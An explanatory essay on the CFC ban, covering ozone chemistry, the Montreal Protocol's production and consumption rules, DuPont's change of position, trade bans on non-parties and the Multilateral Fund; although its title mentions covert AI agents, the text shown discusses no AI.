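# The ban on CFCs: substitutes, smuggling and the detection of secret CFC-11 emissions, with lessons for finding covert AI agents

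## What CFCs were and what the Montreal Protocol forbids

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are synthetic compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. For much of the twentieth century, manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean metal and electronic parts. When CFCs reach the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere that begins 10 to 15 kilometres above the ground, they destroy ozone, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer, a 1987 treaty, ended almost all legal CFC production, from 1996 in developed countries and from 2010 in developing ones. According to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), it was the first treaty that every country ratified.

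### The chemicals and what they do to ozone

The two most important CFCs were CFC-11 and CFC-12. CFC-11 boils at roughly room temperature. Foam makers mixed it into liquid plastic, where it turned to gas as the mixture warmed and formed the bubbles that make foam light and a good insulator. CFC-12 boils far below freezing, which suits it to refrigeration. It cooled household refrigerators and, above all, cars, and garages often sold it as Freon, a brand name of the American producer DuPont. CFCs were cheap. They are also nontoxic and nonflammable, as Green Matters' *What Are CFCs and Why Are They Banned?* notes, so a leaking refrigerator would not poison anyone or start a fire. The property that turned out to matter most was their great stability in the lower atmosphere, which the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Ozone Layer Protection Glossary* notes.

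Because of that stability, almost nothing near the ground breaks a CFC molecule down. Winds mix the gas around the globe and carry it slowly upwards, until it meets ultraviolet light strong enough to split it and free its chlorine. A chlorine atom (Cl) then pulls one oxygen atom off an ozone molecule (O₃), and the resulting chlorine monoxide (ClO) gives that oxygen up to a free oxygen atom (O):

$$\mathrm{Cl + O_3 \rightarrow ClO + O_2}$$

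$$\mathrm{ClO + O \rightarrow Cl + O_2}$$

These reactions turn ozone into ordinary oxygen (O₂) and leave the chlorine atom unchanged, so it can destroy more ozone. According to *Twenty Questions and Answers About the Ozone Layer* (Salawitch, McBride and colleagues, 2023), one chlorine atom destroys thousands of ozone molecules before it reacts with some other gas, and many thousands over its whole time in the stratosphere.

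### From the 1974 warning to the 1987 treaty

Scientists first measured CFCs in surface air in 1973. A year later the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the chlorine in CFCs could thin the ozone layer. They shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Paul Crutzen for this work. A thinner ozone layer would let more ultraviolet light reach the ground, which would cause more skin cancer and cataracts, weaken immune systems and damage crops. For about a decade the evidence came from laboratory chemistry, models and the steady rise of CFCs in the air. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to cooperate on observation and research but set no limit on any chemical.

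In the same year scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing each spring. Nobody had predicted this "ozone hole". Salawitch and colleagues attribute it to the extreme cold of the polar winter. At any moment, most of the chlorine that CFCs have released in the stratosphere is in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do not attack ozone. But thin clouds form in the stratosphere over Antarctica in winter, and reactions on their particles turn these gases into chlorine monoxide. When sunlight returns, the chlorine monoxide destroys ozone rapidly for weeks.

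Laboratory, field and modelling studies established between 1985 and 1989 that chlorine and bromine caused the ozone loss. Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before the last of these studies was complete. That year, according to UNEP, the world made more than 1.8 million tonnes of the chemicals that the treaty now controls.

### Production and consumption

The treaty does not limit emissions of CFCs, and it does not forbid anyone to own or use them. It limits how much of them a country makes and how much new material reaches its market. *Article 1*, in UNEP's current text of the treaty, defines the two quantities:

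- Production is the amount made, minus any amount that an approved technology destroys, minus any amount that serves entirely as feedstock, that is, as raw material for another chemical.
- Consumption is production plus imports minus exports.

"Consumption" is therefore a technical term. A tonne of CFC-12 counts when a factory makes it or when it crosses a border, not when a mechanic pumps it into a car. The definitions have grown more lenient. UNEP's original 1987 wording of *Article 1* subtracted only destroyed amounts from production. The treaty's member countries, called parties, later added the deduction for feedstock and a sentence excluding recycled material.

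UNEP's text of *Article 3* sets two further rules. First, each country multiplies its tonnage of each chemical by that chemical's ozone-depleting potential, which measures the harm per tonne relative to CFC-11, and adds up the results for the whole group of CFCs. CFC-11 has a potential of 1 by definition. Salawitch and colleagues give 0.038 for HCFC-22, a common hydrochlorofluorocarbon (HCFC), and zero for the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HCFCs were the first replacements for CFCs and HFCs followed, but many of both are strong greenhouse gases. Second, since 1993 a country may not subtract its exports to countries outside the treaty, one of several trade measures that made staying out costly.

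An example with invented figures shows how the count works. Suppose that in 1994 the factories of a developed country make 10,000 tonnes of CFCs, all with a potential of 1. Chemical plants use up 1,000 tonnes as feedstock and an approved incinerator destroys 500, which leaves a production of 8,500. Traders import 2,000 tonnes of new CFCs. They export 3,000 tonnes to other parties and 500 to a country outside the treaty, and those last 500 stay on the exporter's account:

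$$8{,}500 + 2{,}000 - 3{,}000 = 7{,}500 \text{ tonnes of consumption}$$

In 1994 the ceiling for developed countries was a quarter of the 1986 level. If this country produced 36,000 tonnes in 1986 and consumed 24,000, its 1994 limits are 9,000 tonnes for production and 6,000 for consumption. It meets the production limit but exceeds the consumption limit by 1,500 tonnes. Importing refrigerators with CFC-12 in their pipes and 400 tonnes of recycled CFCs would not change this result, because neither counts. Smuggling in another 300 tonnes would not change it either, because the formula includes only reported amounts.

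### The schedule

The 1987 treaty required only a 50 per cent cut in CFCs, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The parties can strengthen the treaty by amendment, which adds new chemicals, or by adjustment, which tightens the timetable for chemicals already listed. In London in 1990, they agreed to phase out CFCs completely, by 2000 in developed countries and by 2010 in developing ones. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996.

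Developing countries that qualify for the later deadlines are known as Article 5 countries, after the clause that grants them the delay. They also receive money for the costs of the change, from a Multilateral Fund into which richer parties pay. UNEP's *Annex A* timetable sets the obligations side by side:

| | Developed countries | Article 5 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1986 | average of 1995–97 |
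| Freeze at the baseline | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| 50% below baseline | no such step | January 2005 |
| 75% below baseline | January 1994 | no such step |
| 85% below baseline | no such step | January 2007 |
| Zero | January 1996 | January 2010 |

For fourteen years, new CFCs were illegal in half of the world and legal in the other half, and no instrument can distinguish CFC-12 made for a permitted market from CFC-12 made for a forbidden one.

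### What stayed legal

Even "zero" has exceptions. Five kinds of CFC supply or use remained lawful after the deadlines, some of them only for a time:

- Essential uses. The parties can vote to allow production for a purpose that they agree is essential. Propellant for asthma inhalers became the best-known case.
- Feedstock. A plant may go on making a controlled chemical if another process uses it up entirely. UNEP's *Annex I*, which contains the reporting forms, gives the example of carbon tetrachloride, itself a controlled substance, as the raw material for CFC-11 and CFC-12. Some feedstock leaks on the way, and those losses are a source of emissions in their own right.
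- Used and recycled material. A firm may recover CFCs from old machines, clean them and sell them, at home or abroad. The parties decided at their fourth meeting, in 1992, to leave this trade out of the consumption figure.
- Equipment already in service. Owners could keep their refrigerators, cars and insulated walls. The treaty's definition of a controlled substance leaves out any CFC inside a manufactured product, so that a cylinder of CFC-12 counts and an air conditioner full of it does not.
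- Production for developing countries. Factories in developed countries could go on making CFCs to meet the "basic domestic needs" of Article 5 countries.

The last of these permitted substantial production. Under UNEP's text of *Article 2A*, a developed country could from 1996 make as much each year for this purpose as its 1995 to 1997 average. The allowance fell to 80 per cent of that average in 2003, 50 per cent in 2005 and 15 per cent in 2007, and ended in 2010. A European or American plant could therefore lawfully fill cylinders for years after selling new CFCs had become illegal in its own country.

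Several of these exceptions depend on facts that can't be learned by examining the material, such as whether a cylinder of CFC-12 is "new" or "recycled", or whether it is bound for Mexico or Miami. The answer depends on the cylinder's history and papers, so anyone who could falsify the papers could pass off banned goods as permitted ones.

### Who checks the figures

UNEP's text of *Article 7* requires every party to report its own yearly production, imports and exports of each controlled substance to the treaty's Secretariat in Nairobi, with separate entries for feedstock and for amounts destroyed. The figures are due within nine months of the end of the year, so a tonne of CFC-11 made in early January can go unreported for almost 21 months without any breach of the rules. Parties report gross amounts, and the Secretariat deducts feedstock and essential uses, as UNEP's instructions explain.

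The Secretariat compiles the countries' reports for the yearly meeting of the parties and for an Implementation Committee, which takes up cases of non-compliance. UNEP's compilation for 2023 and 2024 still relies on what countries submit. Article 7 gives nobody the power to enter a factory or examine a company's records, and the treaty has no inspectorate. The system is therefore vulnerable to governments that lie and to honest mistakes. If a workshop makes CFC-11 in secret, the ministry that fills in the form may not know about it and may report zero in good faith.

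The reports can be checked independently because CFCs end up in the air, where anyone with the right instrument can measure them. Scientists can use the measured concentration of each gas and the known rate at which the atmosphere destroys it to work out how much the world emits in a year, then compare that with the reports. But the reports cover production, and CFCs can escape into the air years or decades after they are made.

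### The bank

The "bank" is the CFCs that have been made but have not yet escaped into the air. They are held in foam, cooling equipment and stockpiles. A spray can releases its CFCs within months of being sold. A refrigerator may hold its charge until it is scrapped. Foam in a wall or roof loses its CFC-11 over decades and releases more when it is broken up during demolition.

Because of the bank, emissions continued after production stopped. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) estimates that in 2020, ten years after the last general deadline, the world still emitted 45,000 ± 10,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and 25,000 ± 20,000 tonnes of CFC-12.

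A simple model shows how emissions should decline once production stops. Suppose the bank holds *B* gigagrams and a fixed share *f* of it escapes each year. Annual emissions are then *f* × *B*, and with no new production, the bank and its emissions both shrink by the share *f* every year. For illustration, a bank of 1,500 gigagrams with a release rate of 3 per cent would emit 45 gigagrams a year at first and about 33 after ten years, and its emissions would take about 23 years to halve. Real release rates differ between products and change as buildings and machines age, but if everyone obeys the treaty, air measurements should still show emissions falling slowly.

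CFCs stay in the atmosphere for a long time after they escape. Salawitch and colleagues give CFC-11 an atmospheric lifetime of 52 years and CFC-12 one of 102 years. A gas's lifetime is the time it takes for about 63 per cent of it to disappear. Between 1993 and 2020, the concentration of CFC-11 fell by only 16 per cent and that of CFC-12 by less than 3 per cent. NOAA therefore expects ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the globe, around 2045 over the Arctic and around 2066 over Antarctica.

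The bank makes secret production harder to detect because nobody can measure it directly. Analysts have to estimate it from decades of production figures and from assumptions about how fast each product leaks, and small errors matter. If the share that escapes in the example were 4 per cent instead of 3, lawful emissions would be 60 gigagrams instead of 45, and the extra 15 could hide a good deal of secret production or be mistaken for it. NOAA concludes that emissions from banks are still too uncertain, and the network of measuring stations too patchy, to establish whether all of the unexpected emissions from CFC-11 made in breach of the treaty after 2012 have ended.

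## Why CFC producers accepted the ban

A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont was the largest of them. DuPont opposed restrictions for more than ten years, but in September 1986 it backed an international limit on production, and in March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. Writers on the treaty still disagree about why it changed its position.

### DuPont's opposition, 1974 to 1985

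In the mid-1970s DuPont owned more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study to which DuPont officials contributed. By the 1980s CFCs brought in about $600 million a year, some 2 per cent of DuPont's sales, but the business was not very profitable. Its operating income after tax was around 3 per cent of revenue, which works out to about $18 million a year.

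After Molina and Rowland published their warning in 1974, DuPont and other producers put $3 million to $5 million into academic research, and DuPont asked Congress and the regulators to wait two or three years for the results. A spokesman estimated that industries tied to CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people. In a newspaper advertisement of June 1975, DuPont said it was prepared to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone. Two weeks later, according to Greenpeace's hostile account, *Du Pont*, a trade magazine reported that the company's chairman had called the theory "a science fiction tale...a load of rubbish...utter nonsense".

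CFC producers began losing customers before the science was settled. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced it would stop using CFC propellants, and other large brands followed. American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half (Sunstein 2007, *Of Montreal and Kyoto*). In 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in all but essential sprays.

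The American ban on CFCs in spray cans left the country's factories with more capacity than orders, and Maxwell and Briscoe show that the real price of CFCs then stayed flat for over a decade. European governments refused to adopt the same ban, so Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain and Atochem in France kept selling CFCs for spray cans. The American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the global market. From then on, DuPont had good reason to fear any rule that applied only in the United States.

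In 1980 EPA proposed to extend its controls to other uses, and DuPont helped organise a lobby of producers and users, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. The lobby was hardly needed, because National Academy of Sciences reports in 1982 and 1983 put the expected ozone loss at 2 to 4 per cent, down from earlier estimates of 10 to 15 per cent, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. DuPont stopped funding its research on replacements. Its scientists had identified several candidates by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too costly. Richard Heckert, later the company's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

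### The reversals of 1986 and 1988

News of the Antarctic ozone hole came in 1985, when EPA was already facing a legal deadline. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued the agency for failing to act on its 1980 finding that CFCs were dangerous. The settlement obliged EPA to decide on domestic production by 1986, according to *Clean Air Warrior*, an interview published by NRDC. EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85 per cent cut would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere.

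In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the evidence for the company. By then growing sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the lost aerosol sales. Steed and McFarland ran atmospheric models that assumed continued growth, and almost every scenario produced a significant loss of ozone. They concluded that the world should hold production at its existing level. Senior managers agreed, and in September 1986, after the Alliance announced a similar shift, DuPont made its new position public.

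Even a freeze changed what customers would buy, because a manufacturer planning a new line of refrigerators would hesitate to design it around a chemical whose supply could no longer grow. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont understood this and saw the freeze as the first step towards a market in replacements. DuPont sold CFC-11 and CFC-12 as bulk commodities at heavy discounts. Forecasts put the price of the replacements at five to ten times that of CFCs. Making them required difficult chemistry and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, which only a few large firms could build.

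DuPont still wanted a slow transition, over 20 to 30 years, while EPA and the environmental groups wanted ten. DuPont supported the treaty's 50 per cent cut partly because the alternative seemed to be stricter domestic law. When a group of senators urged the company in February 1988 to stop making CFCs, it answered that the evidence did not justify dramatic reductions.

Weeks later, on 15 March, the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists convened by NASA, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent, and by up to 6 per cent in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed recommended that DuPont end nearly all CFC production, and within days the company announced that it would. But DuPont went on making CFCs, lawfully, into the mid-1990s, saying that governments and customers still needed them.

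### Replacing CFCs, use by use

The cost of giving up CFCs depended on their use. In a spray can, the gas only has to push the contents out, and other gases and simple pumps could do that. American production of CFC aerosols fell by nearly 95 per cent after the 1978 ban, at little cost to anyone except the CFC producers. DuPont was developing a less harmful propellant, but the market changed before the company could sell it.

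Electronics firms used another compound, CFC-113, to wash circuit boards after soldering. This was the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business, and the company expected to sell those customers a replacement solvent. Instead of waiting for it, some firms switched to water-based cleaning, and others changed the soldering process so that the boards needed no cleaning, which can save money on solvent and washing. An environmental manager at one large electronics firm told Maxwell and Briscoe that "the writing was on the wall" and that the firm preferred to move at its own pace.

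Foam makers in richer countries also stopped using CFCs quickly. Packaging foam could be replaced by other materials, and some foam makers adopted blowing agents from outside the CFC family. Insulating foam was harder to make without CFCs because the gas in the bubbles provides part of the insulation, and many producers switched first to HCFCs. A price gap between CFC-11 and its replacements persisted and later mattered in China.

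Refrigeration and air conditioning needed chemicals that behaved much like CFCs. DuPont sold its new products for these uses, above all HFC-134a, which carmakers chose for air conditioning. Even a steep rise in the price of the refrigerant added little to the price of new equipment. To use invented figures, if a $600 refrigerator contains $1 worth of CFC-12 and the replacement costs ten times as much, the refrigerator costs $9 more, or 1.5 per cent. Manufacturers also had to redesign compressors and other parts, but they could do so when they next brought out a new model.

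The main expense was existing equipment. A system built for CFC-12 could not use HFC-134a unless a mechanic converted it, and American companies and households owned billions of dollars' worth of these systems. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the owners worried most that a rapid phase-out would make working equipment obsolete. DuPont's 1988 announcement alarmed large users for this reason, and demand for CFC-12 to refill old car air conditioners later supported a black market.

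Forecasts of the total cost varied widely. *Social Cost of Technical Control Options to Reduce Emissions* (Camm, Quinn and colleagues, RAND Corporation, 1986) estimated what specific technical changes would cost the United States. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) also modelled changes in behaviour, such as garages recovering more refrigerant from cars or electronics firms wasting less solvent, and tested what would happen if the substitutes came late. It estimated that the treaty's cuts would cost $21 billion. In the 1990s *The High Cost Of Cool*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, forecast $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over ten years for American refrigeration and air conditioning alone. That forecast was for a complete phase-out by 1996, so it does not directly contradict EPA's.

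Sunstein reports that actual costs were lower than the government had expected, and credits technological innovation. Maxwell and Briscoe found in 1997 that demand for CFC-11 and CFC-12 had fallen faster than DuPont anticipated and that the high price of substitutes had not been a serious obstacle. No source gives a final cost for the United States on the same basis as the forecasts, so the size of the overestimate is uncertain. Forecasters could estimate the price of a substitute chemical fairly well, but it was harder to foresee that a whole industry would find a way to do without one.

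### The American cost-benefit figures

Within the Reagan administration, the EPA wanted deep cuts, but the Office of Management and Budget resisted them. Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, wrote in his memoir *Ozone Diplomacy* that a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers brought "a major break". A memorandum by council member Moore (1987), in *Ozone Background Paper*, gives the reasoning and is dated 15 May, four months before the treaty.

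Moore took EPA's projections of skin cancer and multiplied the lives saved by a standard value per life, discounting those saved in the future. A freeze followed by a 20 per cent cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths among Americans then alive or born by 2075. It would cost at most $13 billion and bring benefits of about $1.3 trillion. A further 30 per cent cut would save another 78,700 lives, worth $106 billion, so most of the gain came from the freeze and the first cut. Five days later, the Domestic Policy Council's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), a paper for the White House, called the costs of inaction "potentially enormous".

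EPA's own figures were larger still. Sunstein reproduces them from *Environment and Statecraft*, a book by the economist Scott Barrett. They compare the treaty with a case in which the United States made the same cuts and nobody else did. Money is in 1985 dollars:

| | No controls | United States alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | none | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
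| Costs to the United States | none | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

The United States could not have saved the ozone layer by acting alone, because growth in CFC use elsewhere would have destroyed almost as much ozone by 2100 anyway. But it would have delayed the damage, and many Americans would have avoided cancer in the meantime. The delay was worth 38 per cent of the treaty's benefits, at the same $21 billion cost as under the treaty. These figures are for the treaty's 50 per cent cut, and do not show that a complete American phase-out would have been worth the cost.

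The benefits are so large because EPA counted harm through 2165, including more than five million skin cancer deaths if nobody acted, and discounted the future at a low rate. Moore's version also assumed that people would not protect themselves by staying out of the sun. Sunstein acknowledges that EPA may have had an interest in a favourable result. But the benefits of acting alone were 65 times the costs, so they would still have been well above the costs even if EPA had exaggerated them tenfold.

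Sunstein thinks this is why the treaty was easier to reach than most. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does best by not paying for cuts itself, whatever the others do. The United States did not have that incentive, and many countries did cut their CFCs earlier and further than the treaty required. They still needed an agreement, because most of the long-run benefit depended on other countries cutting too. The figures also gave American producers reason to take the threat of domestic regulation seriously. But they cannot explain DuPont's first reversal, which came eight months before Moore's memorandum. EPA's formal analysis came even later, with a draft accompanying the proposed rule of December 1987, after governments had signed the treaty.

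### What moved DuPont

Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, asks whether substitute technology or regulation came first. Jehn writes in a 2026 blog post that the producers changed their minds only after they had found substitutes. Sunstein, citing Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, also links the producers' 1986 shift to progress on substitutes. European officials suspected at the time that American firms had secretly developed some.

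The threat of regulation explains DuPont's research spending on CFC substitutes much better than a technical breakthrough does. The company spent $3 million to $4 million a year in the mid-1970s, when Congress was debating a ban, and nothing in the early 1980s, when the threat had receded. After the discovery of the ozone hole, it spent about $5 million. The large sums came after the Montreal Protocol, and by 1993 DuPont reported having invested more than $500 million. Its scientists had known of the main candidates since the late 1970s, but the company had no customers for them while CFCs remained legal and cheap. Aerosols are the exception, because alternatives to CFCs were ready before the ban.

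Another 2026 blog post, *Lessons from Ozone*, goes further and overstates the case by saying that DuPont called substitutes impossible until the law required them. Industry conceded before the treaty that it could have substitutes within about five years, and Maxwell and Briscoe think this greatly strengthened the argument for a phase-out. In 1987, governments needed to believe that substitutes would come, even if the products weren't finished yet.

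The commercial explanation rests mainly on the difference between DuPont and its European rivals. ICI had access to the same science, yet in 1986 and 1987 the British government, anxious about ICI's position, resisted deep cuts. Benedick thought the European producers wanted to keep their market dominance and put off the cost of switching. DuPont had already lost its aerosol business and had less to protect. It also insisted on a treaty with the widest possible membership, so that production could not move to countries outside it. A company hoping to sell expensive replacements worldwide would want such a treaty. ICI changed its position later, once it saw the same opportunity.

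DuPont's patents on CFCs had expired in the 1940s, which rules out the common claim that it wanted the ban because they were running out. The profit motive is also an incomplete explanation. DuPont expected to sell smaller volumes, it lost the electronics business entirely, and in 1990 Congress imposed a windfall tax on CFCs and restricted the HCFCs with which DuPont had planned to meet up to 40 per cent of future demand. These setbacks show that DuPont misjudged its prospects, but they are weak evidence of what it hoped for in 1986. Sunstein concludes that its reasons "remain unclear" and also gives weight to public relations.

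DuPont's executives maintained that they had followed the science. One of them told Congress that nobody mentioned the financial effect of the 1988 decision during the week it was made. The timing gives this some support. In the few weeks since DuPont had refused the senators, the Ozone Trends Panel had reported, while the company's commercial position had hardly changed. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that DuPont had been moving towards substitutes since 1986 and that its officials knew the panel's findings would bring the legal deadlines forward. Both accounts can be true, since the science largely determined when DuPont moved and the prospect of a protected market made the move affordable. In the early 1980s, without the threat of regulation, neither had been enough to keep even a small research programme going.

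### HFCs and the Kigali Amendment

Switching to HFCs solved the ozone problem, but HFCs also warm the climate, and some trap thousands of times as much heat as the same amount of carbon dioxide. By the early 1990s, some car executives already doubted whether HFC-134a would remain acceptable in the long run. CFCs are strong greenhouse gases too, so replacing them still slowed global warming. But demand for cooling kept growing, and HFC emissions grew with it.

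In 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to add HFCs to the treaty. The Kigali Amendment requires countries to cut production and consumption of HFCs in steps rather than ban them outright. Developed countries had to start cutting in 2019. Most developing countries were given later start dates, and a few of the hottest, including India and Pakistan, need not begin until 2032. According to *Lessons from Ozone*, climate scientists estimated that full compliance would avoid up to 0.4 °C of warming by 2100.

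Producers also supported the restrictions on HFCs, and they again had substitutes to sell. Manufacturers backed the American rule that cuts HFCs by 85 per cent, as Courthouse News reported, and a trade association had joined 35 other industry and environmental organisations in petitioning for a phase-down. DuPont's refrigerant business now belongs to Chemours, which DuPont spun off in 2015. Chemours invested hundreds of millions of dollars in HFOs, the next generation of refrigerants, and in May 2017 its chief executive met the head of the EPA to discuss them. The Intercept (2018), drawing on records the EPA released, reported that the company wanted the agency's help in promoting HFOs and holding off alternatives that were better for the environment.

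## Trade restrictions and payments that brought countries in

By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol. Many had less reason to join than the United States, which stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. A small or poor country that used few CFCs would hardly affect the ozone layer by giving them up, and it would benefit from other countries' cuts whether it joined or not. It might also gain business by staying out, because factories could move there to make CFCs, or refrigerators that used them, for sale in countries that had cut back. In response, the negotiators restricted trade with non-members in 1987 and added payments in 1990.

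### Article 4

Article 4 of the treaty restricts trade with countries that have not joined. Its first restriction, a ban on importing CFCs from them, took effect on 1 January 1990, a year after the treaty entered into force.

A ban on exports to non-parties followed on 1 January 1993. In the 1987 wording of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, it applied only to developing-country parties, so developed countries could go on supplying non-parties within their own consumption limits. The parties closed this gap in the London Amendment of 1990, and the current text of *Article 4* forbids every party to export CFCs to non-parties. It also bars new subsidies, credits or guarantees for exporting CFC plants to them.

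Banning imports of products containing CFCs took longer because the parties first had to agree on a list. They adopted one in Nairobi in June 1991, as Annex D. It covers air conditioners for cars and trucks, refrigerators and other cooling equipment, spray cans except medical ones, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pipe covers, and pre-polymers (part-made ingredients for plastic foam). According to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), the list took effect on 27 May 1992, and parties then had a year to ban imports of these goods from non-parties. A party could object, and Singapore accepted the list only for spray cans and for cooling equipment other than household refrigerators and freezers. Parties that accepted the whole list had to turn away a non-party's air conditioner containing CFC-12, even though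 the CFC-12 inside did not count as consumption.

The 1987 text also required the parties to decide within five years whether they could restrict goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards washed in CFC-113. A ban would have threatened the electronics exports of any country outside the treaty. But a customs officer can't tell from a finished board how the factory cleaned it, so enforcement would have depended on inspecting or certifying plants abroad. In 1993 the parties concluded that a ban was not feasible "at this stage", according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/17*. They asked their expert panel to keep the question under review but have never adopted a ban.

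The parties could exempt a non-party from the trade bans if it supplied data showing that it had made all the required cuts and had itself stopped trading with other non-parties. The 1987 wording allowed exemptions only from the import bans, and the amended version extended them to the export bans. In 1992 the parties offered a provisional exemption from the export bans to any non-party that sent in its data by 31 March 1993. Malta, Jordan, Poland and Turkey did so while they completed their ratification of the London Amendment, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/3* extended their exemption on condition that they also proved compliance for 1993. The exemption left little reason to stay outside the treaty altogether, because a country that did so had to meet the same obligations as a party to keep its trade, but had no vote and no claim on the treaty's funds.

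Each new group of controlled chemicals also renews the threat of trade restrictions, because a country that has not accepted the controls on a chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical. The ban on trading HFCs with countries outside the Kigali Amendment does not begin until 2033.

### The participation game

The economist Scott Barrett, whose *Environment and Statecraft* supplied the cost figures in the previous section, argues that governments would have faced a prisoner's dilemma without the trade bans. In his account, the bans meant that countries lost more by staying out as membership grew, until every remaining country preferred to join.

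As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are ten identical countries. Giving up CFCs costs a country 6 and benefits each of the ten, including itself, by 2. Trade in CFCs and CFC products between any two countries is worth 2 to each.

If there is no trade ban, a country that joins pays 6 and gets back only 2 from its own cuts. It is 4 worse off, however many others have joined. So nobody joins, although all ten would gain if they joined together. With a ban, members trade only with members and outsiders only with outsiders. If *k* other countries have joined, the tenth country's payoffs are:

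$$\text{join: } 2(k+1) - 6 + 2k = 4k - 4$$

$$\text{stay out: } 2k + 2(9-k) = 18$$

| Other countries in the treaty | No ban: join | No ban: stay out | Ban: join | Ban: stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 18 | −4 | 18 |
| 3 | 20 | 24 | 8 | 18 |
| 5 | 24 | 28 | 16 | 18 |
| 6 | 26 | 30 | 20 | 18 |
| 9 | 32 | 36 | 32 | 18 |

With these numbers, staying out is always worth 18 under the ban, because each new member gives an outsider 2 in ozone protection but takes away 2 in trade. A country stays out if five others have joined and joins if six have. Because of this tipping point, a treaty with five members would lose its members, while one with seven would grow to ten. Once all ten are in, the ban works without being applied, so nobody loses any trade.

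The first few members of such a treaty would do badly, as the top rows show. To protect them, the negotiators agreed that the Protocol would enter into force only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it. The United States and the European Community made up most of that share, so a country deciding whether to join after 1989 already faced a large bloc.

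Trade threats often fail because carrying them out also hurts the country that makes them. Barrett thinks the treaty's threat was credible because members had their own reasons to restrict trade. If outsiders could sell CFCs and refrigerators in members' markets, production would move outside the treaty. Members' factories would lose business, and their countries' cuts would do less for the ozone layer. Economists call this leakage, and the import ban prevented it, so producers inside the treaty had good reason to support the ban. Producers lost some sales to the export ban, but these were sales of products they were already giving up. The burden on members also shrank as the treaty grew. In the example, the last holdout loses trade worth 18, while each of the nine members loses only 2.

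Trade restrictions affected some countries more than others. A country without a CFC plant had to buy from abroad, and the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) cites an estimate that there were only about 15 manufacturers of ozone-depleting substances. Once the manufacturers' governments had joined the treaty, a small importing country outside it could expect to lose most of its supply. China and India could make their own CFCs and had very large home markets, so trade bans threatened their appliance exports but not their ability to put refrigerators in hundreds of millions of homes.

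### The Multilateral Fund

China and India stayed out of the 1987 treaty. Richer countries had produced and used most of the CFCs, and both governments wanted them to pay for the switch to substitutes. India also worried about depending on foreign companies for the new technology, while developed countries wanted to protect those companies' patents.

At the London meeting in June 1990, the parties agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund and to transfer substitutes and technology on fair terms. They gave the Fund $160 million for its first three years and agreed to add up to $80 million if more countries joined, which in practice meant China and India. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. The Stimson Center calls the financial commitment a critical factor in getting more countries to sign.

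The Fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the costs of complying with the treaty beyond what a business would have spent anyway. This keeps donors from paying for ordinary modernisation. Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $1 million of new equipment to stop using CFCs, but would soon have spent $200,000 replacing its old machines. The extra capital cost is $800,000. If the substitute chemicals cost $100,000 more in the first year, and the Fund agrees to cover that year, the grant is $900,000. The factory pays any further price difference itself, so it can still have a reason to go back to CFCs after the grant runs out.

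An Executive Committee of seven members from developing countries and seven from developed ones approves the projects. Its decisions need a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can control the money alone. UN agencies and the World Bank carry out much of the work.

By November 2023, contributions had reached $5 billion. The budget for 2024 to 2026 was a record $965 million, and the estimated need for the following three years was $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for that period. Only $360 million is new money, and the rest is carried over from earlier budgets, allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports. The new budget is a little over half of the lowest estimate, while developing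 countries must phase out HCFCs and begin to cut HFCs.

### What happens when a party breaks the rules

The trade bans and the Fund gave countries reasons to join, but a country that joined could still miss its targets. The parties therefore created a non-compliance procedure. The Implementation Committee, made up of ten parties, runs it with help from the Secretariat.

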